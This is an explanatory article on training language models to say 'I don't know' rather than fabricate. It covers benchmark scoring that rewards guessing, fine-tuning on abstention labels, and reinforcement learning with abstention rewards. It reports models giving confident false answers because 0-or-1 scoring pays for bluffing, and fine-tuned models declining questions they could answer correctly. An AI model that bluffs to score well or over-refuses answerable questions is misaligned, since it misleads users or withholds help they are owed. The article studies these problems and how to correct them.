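# Training Language Models to Abstain: Abstention Rewards and Calibration Losses Against Confident Fabrication

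## Why ordinary training teaches models to guess

Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text, including answers to questions. Some of those answers are false, and the false ones tend to sound as confident as the true ones. Ordinary training teaches models to guess, and developers can counter this habit by training a model to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer or to report how likely its answer is to be right.

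### One question and the terms it needs

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. They told the model to give a date only if it knew the answer. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

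Each of those dates is a *fabrication*, a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Much of the literature calls this a hallucination. "I don't know" would have been an *abstention*, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. This differs from refusing a harmful request, where the model may know the answer. A model that declined every question would never fabricate, but it would be useless. Declining questions that the model would have answered correctly is called *over-abstention*.

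The model could also have answered "15 June, but I'd put that at 1%". The 1% is its *stated confidence*, the probability it reports that its answer is right. Such numbers can only be judged over many answers. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. About 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be right, just as it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%. Calibration alone is a fairly weak guarantee. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the successor to the 2025 paper in the journal *Nature*, point out that a model could always be wrong, always state 0%, and have no calibration error.

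*Coverage* is the share of test questions a model answers. The *error rate* is its number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those it declined.

### Pretraining, and three ways of training afterwards

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, none of which is labeled true or false. The result is a *base model*, which continues text plausibly.

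The 2025 paper proves that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. The proof goes through an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false. Take a set of plausible statements, V of them valid and E of them false. Make a test set that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half random false ones. Let the base model do the sorting, by counting a statement as valid whenever the model's probability of writing it exceeds 1/E. Then:

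error rate of the base model ≥ 2 × (share of the test set it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

For birthdays, V/E is tiny because every person has 364 false dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the probability the training distribution gives them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large gap could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. So where the facts follow no pattern and true statements are hard to sort from false ones, the model has to write falsehoods. According to a second theorem, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times in the text, and models rarely get them wrong.

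(δ is also a kind of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities with which a model writes text, and it has nothing to do with any confidence the model states. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything does terribly on δ and never makes an error. This is why Kalai and colleagues hold that fabrication is inevitable only for base models.)

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, usually with some mix of three methods.

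In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with answers that people or other models have written, and train the model to imitate those answers by making them more probable, word by word. If the answers contain facts the model never learned, it may learn to state facts it has no basis for. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of fabrication and later raised it.

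In *reinforcement learning from checkable answers*, the model writes its own answers, and a program gives each one a *correctness label* by comparing it with a reference solution or, for code, running it against tests. A right answer typically earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and the update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, described the method on the company's podcast as "You got this right, have a cookie", in remarks printed by IBM Think. Answering "I don't know" typically earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

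*Preference data* consists of pairs of answers, each marked to show which answer a rater preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices and supplies the reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication is rewarded more than an admission of ignorance. However, Kalai and colleagues credit both methods with reducing some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A plausible explanation is that raters recognise famous myths but have no way to spot errors in obscure facts, such as someone's birthday.

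### The argument that guessing always wins

The central argument of the 2025 paper is that a test rewards guessing if it gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. The formal version holds whatever the test-taker believes about which answer the grader will accept. Some answer must be acceptable and the list of possible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a positive chance of being accepted, and that answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

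A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 people it knows nothing about can expect to give 10 right answers and 3,640 fabrications. A model that declines to answer gets no points, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks the guesser higher.

The argument applies to any model, including one that can search the web, because it does not depend on where the answers come from. It does not show that this scoring causes existing models to fabricate. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote. When developers use the 0-or-1 score as the reward in reinforcement learning, the score changes the model directly. Public benchmarks influence models indirectly, because people choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's own summary,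 says that evaluations do not directly cause fabrication.

In June 2025 the researchers reviewed the scoring of ten well-known benchmarks, most of them from two popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade chat replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user meaningfully, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a bluff may outscore an honest admission. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the problem matters less for some of them, such as IFEval, which tests whether a model follows writing instructions, a task where "I don't know" hardly comes up. But these were the tests developers advertised. Other benchmarks did credit abstention, but the researchers complain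 that those were rarely featured prominently.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions. A grader marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says a model should ideally give as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible, but developers often report only how many were right. OpenAI used the test to compare two of its 2025 models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last two columns below re-score the published shares of right, wrong and unattempted answers, first by accuracy alone and then at +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

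| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy only | +1 / 0 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

o4-mini wins by two points on accuracy, but it loses by 47 when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. The order flips once the penalty exceeds about 4% of the reward, because o4-mini has only 2 points more right answers but 49 points more wrong ones. Both models score below zero under the equal penalty, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. Even the newer, more cautious model answered too often for this scoring.

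GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini because it abstained more often, not because it knew less. In the 2026 paper's own test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong and gave no answer to 63.2%, against 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6% for o4-mini. The paper then repeats the test with a line added to each question saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped abstaining and was more accurate than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its share of questions answered rose by about 62 percentage points, of which about 6 were right answers and 56 were wrong, so the answers it had been holding back were wrong about nine times in ten.

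### Stating the penalty in the question

A penalty for errors is an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam uses one, and the American SAT once did. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, record that Anthropic used the +1/0/−1 score in a 2026 evaluation. What Kalai and his co-authors add is to print the penalty in the question itself, and to do this in the mainstream benchmarks instead of in yet another specialist test. A question might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points. At a 50% threshold the matching cost is 1 point and at 90% it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

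The test should state its penalty because no single penalty suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up load limit for a lift could kill someone. If the penalty is hidden, the right level of caution is unclear, and a cautious model will beat a bold one under some penalties and lose to it under others. If the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and to decline otherwise. The 2025 paper calls this *behavioural calibration*, and a tester can check it by varying the threshold, without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

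The *Nature* paper tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models (GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%) even though it raised their +1/0/−1 scores (GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28). This is probably the most concrete evidence for the incentive explanation, since a developer watching only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the scoring was included in the questions, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result slightly overstates the benefit, however, because in that case the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

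Stating the penalty made the models more careful, but not careful enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four scored below zero. Instructions alone therefore leave even large commercial models with considerable overconfidence, which training still needs to reduce. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions.

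### Errors that abstention can and cannot prevent

This only helps if something inside the model distinguishes the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its answers often change when the question is repeated. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave different dates when asked several times for an obscure birthday. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated samples. Training can teach a model to decline in response to this kind of instability.

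If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model may give the same wrong answer every time and with high probability, exactly as it would a fact. A model that puts 95% on a false answer will clear a 90% threshold and give the answer, which is the right choice given its own probabilities. Correctness labels might teach it that it does badly on some recognisable type of question, but they can't help it detect an isolated error that it holds as confidently as a fact. Preventing such errors takes better data or an outside check. Some errors fall between guesses and learned falsehoods. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A better model, DeepSeek-R1, gets it right by spelling out the word before counting. OpenAI writes that fabrications are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain, but abstaining when uncertain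 doesn't prevent errors that a model makes with confidence.

Speaking to IBM Think, Santosh Vempala, the co-author from Georgia Tech, was wary of changing pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less. He said researchers do not fully understand why next-word prediction with the standard loss works as well as it does, and that changing this objective might reduce overall performance.

That leaves two remedies, both applied after pretraining. The first teaches the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge, by labeling that response as correct or rewarding it above a wrong answer. The second trains the model to state a confidence that matches how often it is right.

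## Labelling what a model does not know and fine-tuning on "I don't know"

To train a model to say "I don't know" in the right places, developers must first find out which questions it can't answer. They can't tell from the training text, because a model retains only part of it and may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the question of what a model knows with whether it answers correctly when tested. This makes the problem practical, because anyone with a list of questions and answers can run the test.

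### The procedure

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, applied the idea to Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They worked in five steps:

1. Take questions that come with reference answers. They used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with 87,622 in its training part.
2. Have the model answer each question ten times.
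3. Grade the answers. An answer passed if the reference answer appeared somewhere in it.
4. Write a target reply for each question. If all ten answers passed, the question counted as *known* and the target was one of the model's own right answers. Otherwise the question counted as *unknown*, and the target was a stock sentence saying that it was beyond the model's knowledge.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and target replies, with the same loss as in any other supervised fine-tuning.

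This procedure trains the model on the stock sentence as it would on any other answer, and uses no reward or confidence score. Nearly all the important decisions come in steps 2 to 4.

Three groups published versions of this within about three months. The earliest, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), had the model answer each training question once and compared that answer with the reference. In the main version, the training target is always the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. The trained model answers first and then says whether it is sure, which leaves the user to decide what to do with an unsure answer. A variant replaces the answer itself with the expression of uncertainty, which is closer to what most people would call abstention.

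### How many answers, and where to draw the line

Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each try. The chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still produce such a run of failures 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With one try, this bound is 95%, so we learn very little from a single wrong answer. With ten tries it is about 26%, so a model that gets the question right a quarter of the time could still fail ten times in a row. With 256 tries it drops to about 1.2%. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 256 tries to build a baseline of this kind for comparison with its own reinforcement learning method.

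The number of tries matters less than the rule for calling a question unknown. Cheng's group called a question unknown if any of ten answers was wrong, Yang's group only if none of ten was right, and Wei's only if none of 256 was. The table shows how often each rule would label a question "unknown", depending on the model's true chance of answering it correctly.

| True chance of a right answer | One try, wrong (Zhang and colleagues) | Any of 10 wrong (Cheng and colleagues) | None of 10 right (Yang and colleagues) | None of 256 right (Wei and colleagues) |
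|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100% | 90% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Cheng's rule usually assigns "I don't know" as the target for a question that the model gets right nine times in ten, while Wei's rule usually counts a question as known, and uses the reference answer as its target, even if the model gets it right only once in a hundred tries. When one right answer is enough to make a question known, extra sampling makes the labelling less cautious, because each additional try is another chance for a lucky hit and fewer questions receive the "I don't know" target.

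A model is more likely to guess correctly by luck when a question has few possible answers. A model that picked birthdays at random would hit the right date at least once in 256 tries about half the time. If a question has only two possible answers, a guesser will practically never miss 256 times in a row, so the question will almost never be labelled unknown. This may explain why, in Wei and colleagues' tests, the model fine-tuned on these labels declined comparison questions ("Which is larger, A or B?") less often than the original model did (5.8% against 10.7%) and had a higher error rate on them (43.7% against 39.8%).

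Choosing a cut-off also amounts to choosing a penalty for wrong answers. In the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, a confidence threshold *t* corresponds to a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A cut-off of one right answer in ten therefore implies a penalty of about 0.1 points, and a cut-off above nine in ten implies a penalty of more than 9. Neither cut-off is wrong in itself, but Cheng and colleagues write that they chose theirs "for the sake of simplicity", and that choice strongly affected the model's behaviour.

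They also tested other cut-offs. Lower ones produced more correct answers and fewer refusals, while higher ones raised the "truthful rate", which is the share of questions answered correctly plus the share correctly declined. A high cut-off scores well on this measure partly because declining any question labelled "unknown" counts as truthful, even if the model gets that question right nine times in ten. They then trained one model on the datasets from all ten cut-offs together, with a line in each prompt stating how cautious to be, so that a user could change the cut-off without retraining.

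Yang and colleagues' "multisample" version needs no cut-off. It makes each of the ten answers a separate training example, keeping the right answers and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know", so a question that the model got right nine times yields nine answers and one abstention. If the model learned these proportions exactly and then always gave its most likely reply, it would answer roughly when it was right more than half the time. That is the best policy when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one.

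Questions can also be sorted without reference answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured how much they varied, using the entropy −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the share of the ten answers that were *a*. Entropy is zero if all ten agree and highest if all ten differ. They marked the more variable half of the questions as unsure, and this generally ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the one-try labels did. This method can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because ten identical answers have an entropy of zero.

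These labels depend on *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At temperature 0 the model always writes the most likely next word, so ten samples would be identical. Zhang's group sampled at 0.7 for the entropy version and Wei's at 0.6. The labels describe the model at the sampling temperature, but developers often test the finished model at 0. A question that the model gets right in 60% of its samples will often come out right at temperature 0, so a strict cut-off can train the model to decline questions it would have answered correctly.

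### Grading the answers

The simplest grader is a program that looks for the reference answer in the model's reply. Cheng and colleagues relied on earlier work which found that such matching agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Wei and colleagues give an example about how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a sentence saying she has never won it, and the model answered 0. A string match would mark this wrong, but the language model they used as a judge marked it correct.

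They instructed the judge to treat the reference as always correct, to accept a number only if it matched almost exactly, and to reject a list unless it contained exactly the same items. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT first extract a short answer from the reply and then rate how well it agreed with the reference.

How much a grading error matters depends on the labelling rule. If any failure among ten answers makes a question unknown, a grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording will label known questions as unknown. If a single pass among 256 makes a question known, the more harmful error is accepting a wrong answer. Under that rule, a grader that accepted 1% of wrong answers at random would label 92% of the questions the model can't answer at all as known. The true figure would probably be lower, since real grading errors aren't random and a grader tends to make the same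 mistake about the same answer. Wei's group never tested graders for labelling, but when they replaced the judge with a rule-based grader in reinforcement learning, the model declined almost everything.

### Why the target replies matter so much

It isn't obvious why fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of "I don't know" should change how a model treats questions it has never seen. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer the best explanation so far in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that when a model doesn't know an answer, it falls back on the kind of reply it was fine-tuned to give to other questions it didn't know the answer to.

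The argument is that the target reply to a familiar question is easy to learn because pretraining has already linked the question to its answer. Without such a link, the model can still lower its loss on unfamiliar questions by learning a single distribution of replies, the one that minimises the total loss over all the unfamiliar examples, and using it whatever the question is. The model then answers unfamiliar questions with a plausible name or date if the targets in those examples were names and dates, and with "I don't know" if that was the target.

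The experiments used Llama 2 7B. To measure how unfamiliar a TriviaQA question was, the researchers sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies. The first was trained on the reference answer to every question, the second on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, and the third on the same number of "I don't know" targets assigned to random questions. As test questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers, while the second said "I don't know" more often. The third copy, the control, said it about equally often whether a question was familiar or not, which shows that the model needs the phrase attached to the right questions during training.

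An experiment with multiple-choice questions supports the same point. In the training data, the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each, while the answers to familiar questions were spread equally across all four letters. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. The researchers found a similar pattern in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. If every unfamiliar statement in a reward model's training data was true, the model rated other unfamiliar statements as true.

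Kang and colleagues' account would also explain why ordinary fine-tuning on facts a model never learned can lead it to fabricate. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 13B on the reference answers to 8,000 TriviaQA questions, including about a quarter whose answers the model could hardly have known. They then tested it on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly every time. Accuracy fell to 87.7%. When the target for the unknown questions was "I don't know" instead, accuracy fell only to 95.9%. They suspect that training on the unknown answers caused the drop, which fits that account, but the test wasn't designed to isolate that cause.

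### What the first experiments found

Models fine-tuned this way learn to decline questions, and mostly decline the ones they should. After fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues' Llama-2-7b-chat answered 28.6% of 11,313 test questions correctly and 6.0% incorrectly, and declined the rest, so about 83% of the answers it gave were correct.

However, the fine-tuned model had become far too cautious. The original model had answered 45.05% of the test questions correctly on all ten tries. The fine-tuned model declined about 43% of these, or 19.2% of the test set. Telling the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know kept more right answers (37.4% of the test set), but its truthful rate was lower, at 66.9% against 74.8% for the fine-tuned model.

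Over-abstention was milder in Yang and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, where fine-tuning with the none-of-ten rule made Llama-2-Chat 13B decline 9.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Much of the difference probably comes from the cut-off, although the models also differed in size. Their model also declined a smaller share of the questions it should have, only 47.7% of those that neither the original nor the fine-tuned version could answer. The multisample version declined 67.7% of such questions, but also 15.9% of those the original model had answered correctly.

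Yang and colleagues tested whether the model learns something general about what it does not know, or only which trivia questions to avoid. They used 1,000 questions asking who had written a given scientific paper from 2023, which their model could not have known. The version trained with the none-of-ten rule declined 34.2% of them, and the multisample version declined 86.2%. Abstention therefore carries over to new material, but how far depends heavily on how the labels express uncertainty. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" did little harm to helpfulness on ordinary requests such as summaries and creative writing, where GPT-4 rated the multisample model 8.56 out of 10, against 8.62 for the original.

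Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to compare because they used average precision, which ranks answers from most to least confident and is higher when the right ones come first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with their method and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with both, at 25.0 and 24.2, and did slightly worse with their method on subjects left out of training. Cheng and colleagues also found that larger models did better, with the truthful rate rising from 74.8% at 7 billion parameters to 80.6% at 70 billion. Average precision doesn't measure how many right answers a model would withhold once it started declining, and withholding right answers turned out to be the method's main weakness.

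### Keeping the parts a model can get right

When a model declines a whole question, it also withholds the part of the answer it knows. For example, its biography of a minor politician may contain six correct facts and two invented ones. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled pieces of answers instead of whole answers in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*.

An earlier version of the paper, *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), gives the details. The pretrained model is given four sample questions with answers and then answers a fifth. A language model or a simple rule splits the response into fragments, such as single facts, steps of a calculation or lines of code. Llama3-405B, a much larger model with access to a reference solution or a Wikipedia article, grades the fragments. In a biography, where each fact stands alone, the wrong facts are removed and the rest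 becomes the training target. In mathematics, later steps depend on earlier ones, so if the fourth step is wrong, the target keeps the first three and ends with "Unsure from here".

Developers can set how cautious the model should be. They sample several responses per question, sort them from worst to best by the share of correct fragments, and build the target from the response at a chosen position. With ten responses, a setting of 0.1 selects the worst, which trains the model to attempt little, and a setting of 1 selects the best, which trains it to attempt more.

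Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming, with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across all settings, the average share of correct fragments rose by 15% and a combined score for correctness and completeness rose by 4% over the baselines. In the headline result, 87% of fragments from Llama3-70B at its most cautious were correct, up from 51% with standard fine-tuning, but its responses were only 53% as complete.

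Losing almost half the content is a serious drawback, though a less cautious setting loses less. In the biographies, the model leaves out facts it is unsure of without marking the gap, which I think is another drawback for readers who want to know what is missing. The researchers also tried a version that avoids this by keeping doubtful fragments and marking them "Unsure". The grader, Llama3-405B, made some mistakes. On 300 hand-checked responses per subject, it mislabelled between 0.27 and 1.14 fragments per response on average. The method also needs reference solutions, which for mathematics and code had to include the intermediate steps.

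### What the method costs in right answers

Wei and colleagues ran the most revealing later test. Their R-Tuning baseline is their own version of the method. It uses the none-of-256 rule and replaces the answer with "I don't know", whereas the original method kept the answer and added a note. They trained it on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The figures below are averages over the four sets for models answering without retrieved documents.

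| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | −38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on "I don't know" | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | −1.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, fine-tuned on "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −13.6 |

Qwen lost more than half of its right answers but avoided about four errors for each one lost, which is a net gain if an error loses as many points as a right answer earns. It still scored slightly below 0, the score of a model that declines every question. Llama avoided only 1.6 errors per right answer lost.

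The accuracy losses are large mainly when a model has to answer from memory, and they nearly disappear when it can read retrieved documents. With retrieval, Qwen's accuracy fell from 38.6% to 37.7% while its error rate fell from 46.5% to 35.6%, and Llama's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 40.1%.

The none-of-256 rule led to a surprising amount of declining, given that it reserves "I don't know" for questions the model practically never gets right. One likely reason is that all those questions share a single target reply, while each right answer appears only once or a few times. The shared reply would then be by far the easiest to learn, and the model would give it even to slightly unfamiliar questions.

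The worst result came on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to the training questions. The original model solved 83.0% of them. After fine-tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. Training on "I don't know" was not the only cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with no abstentions, also cut accuracy to 16.3%. Training on bare short answers had probably taught both models to skip their working. A third version supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned it on reasoning that the model had written itself, choosing passages that ended in "I don't know" for the unknown questions, and it still solved 79.5% of the problems. On the memory questions, this version kept Qwen's accuracy intact and lowered its error rate to 48.4%, a much smaller gain, but Llama's error rate rose.

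These numbers come from a paper that proposes a rival method, so its authors had an incentive to make R-Tuning look weak, and they chose which version of it to build. But they say they searched widely for good training settings, and their figures agree with those of Cheng and colleagues, who had no such incentive and found heavy over-abstention in their own method.

### Labels go out of date

The labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning. During training, it may learn to answer some questions marked unknown and forget the answers to some marked known. Because the labels don't change, training still teaches it to decline the first group and answer the second.

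The clearest evidence that mismatched labels do harm comes from an extreme case, in which Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models of similar size, Mistral and Baichuan2. Its share of correct answers fell from 28.6% with its own labels to 18.4% with Mistral's and 8.9% with Baichuan2's. However, part of this drop was due to the greater number of "I don't know" targets in the other two sets rather than the mismatch.

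Wei and colleagues saw a milder version when they added fixed labels to reinforcement learning. For each question marked unknown, the model earned +1 for declining and −1 for anything else, so it was penalized even for a right answer it had learned during training. Right minus wrong answers was 23.2 with the labels and 25.6 without them. The researchers attributed the difference to the labels staying fixed while the model changed. That is plausible, but the gap is small and they didn't test the explanation separately.

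Developers can refresh the data during training. In the same paper, repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, with new answer pairs from the latest model each time, raised the score from −10.1 to 12.6 over three further rounds, but a fourth lowered it to −2.0. Refreshing helps, but it adds sampling and grading to every round, and developers have to know when to stop.

### A starting point for reinforcement learning

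Despite these faults, fine-tuning on "I don't know" is easy to run. It needs no reward model and no change to the loss, and Yang and colleagues got useful results from 8,000 questions. It can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen replies that the model already produces. Cheng and colleagues searched the original Llama-2-7b-chat's replies for phrases such as "not sure" and found very few, so a reward for abstaining would have had almost no such replies to strengthen. Newer models need this preparation less. Qwen2.5-7B already declined about 16% of questions before any further training when the prompt allowed it to decline.

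Cheng's group tried such a two-stage approach with preference data. They fine-tuned a model on half of their questions, sampled its replies to the other half, and built preference pairs from those replies. A right answer was preferred to "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer for unknown ones. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs brought right answers back up from 28.6% to 39.3% of the TriviaQA test and raised the truthful rate from 74.8% to 77.9%. On Natural Questions, right answers also rose, from 15.9% to 20.9%, but the model now answered too many questions it should have declined, and its truthful rate fell from 69.9% to 66.5%.

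## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" requires developers to label questions in advance as known or unknown, so that it can be trained to decline the unknown ones. In reinforcement learning, developers instead choose only three scores, for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and the model learns from its own attempts when abstaining scores better than answering. They still need reference answers so that a grader can score the attempts.

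### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention *r*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining scores *r*. Answering is better when

*p* > (λ + *r*) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the *answer threshold*.

| Right | Wrong | Abstention | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
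| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 75% |
| +1 | −4.5 | 0 | 82% |

The threshold is how far the abstention score lies along the scale from the wrong-answer score to the right-answer score. In the first row, −0.5 is a quarter of the way from −1 to +1, so the threshold is 25%. Training can therefore favour abstention over error without giving it a positive reward. In that row, abstaining scores −0.5, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores −0.8 on average. If an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero, and a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found this problem in ordinary benchmarks.

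With *r* = 0, the formula simplifies to λ/(1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses this version to match the penalty to the stakes, suggesting λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100, a threshold of 99%, for medical diagnosis. It traces the trade-off between error and abstention to research on classifiers with a "reject option", including C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*.

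### How GRPO applies the threshold

Wei and colleagues trained their models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a grader gives each one a reward, and GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes an answer's words more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO limits how far one update can move a word's probability, and a further term penalises the model for drifting from its original version.

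In a group of four responses with one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the abstention's advantage is 0.25/0.83, or about +0.30. The right answer's advantage is about +1.51 and each wrong answer's is about −0.90. If the group instead has two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1 and the mean is +0.25. The abstention's reward is still 0, but its advantage falls to about −0.30.

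Whatever the three scores are, an abstention has a positive advantage when the share of right answers among the attempts in its group is below the answer threshold. In the two groups above, the shares are one third and two thirds, and the threshold is 50%. Each group therefore provides a rough estimate of *p* for the current model, whereas labels made before fine-tuning go out of date. If the model's true chance of being right is 40%, at least two of three attempts will be right about 35% of the time, and the update will then discourage abstention even though 40% is below the threshold. Such mistakes should mostly average out over many groups.

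A binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including an abstention. The first group would then score 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the abstention would get the same advantage as the two errors, −0.58. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So a binary reward never makes abstaining more likely, and it makes abstaining less likely whenever another attempt succeeds. It discourages wrong guesses just as much, but a guess is sometimes right and earns +1, which an abstention never does. In Wei and colleagues' runs with this reward, abstention soon fell to almost zero.

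With the three-way reward, abstention rose during training in groups with no right answer and fell in groups with at least one. The researchers' formula penalises abstention only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, as the example with an advantage of +0.30 shows, although the researchers describe abstention as penalised in every group with at least one right answer.

GRPO also makes one of the two settings redundant. Adding the same number to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every advantage unchanged. Rewards of +1, +0.5 and −1 for right, abstaining and wrong therefore train a model exactly as +1, 0 and −3 do, and both give a threshold of 75%. A debate about whether abstention "deserves" a positive reward is really a debate about the threshold. (This equivalence can break if developers add other rewards, such as one for correct formatting.)

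### Fewer errors, and the price in right answers

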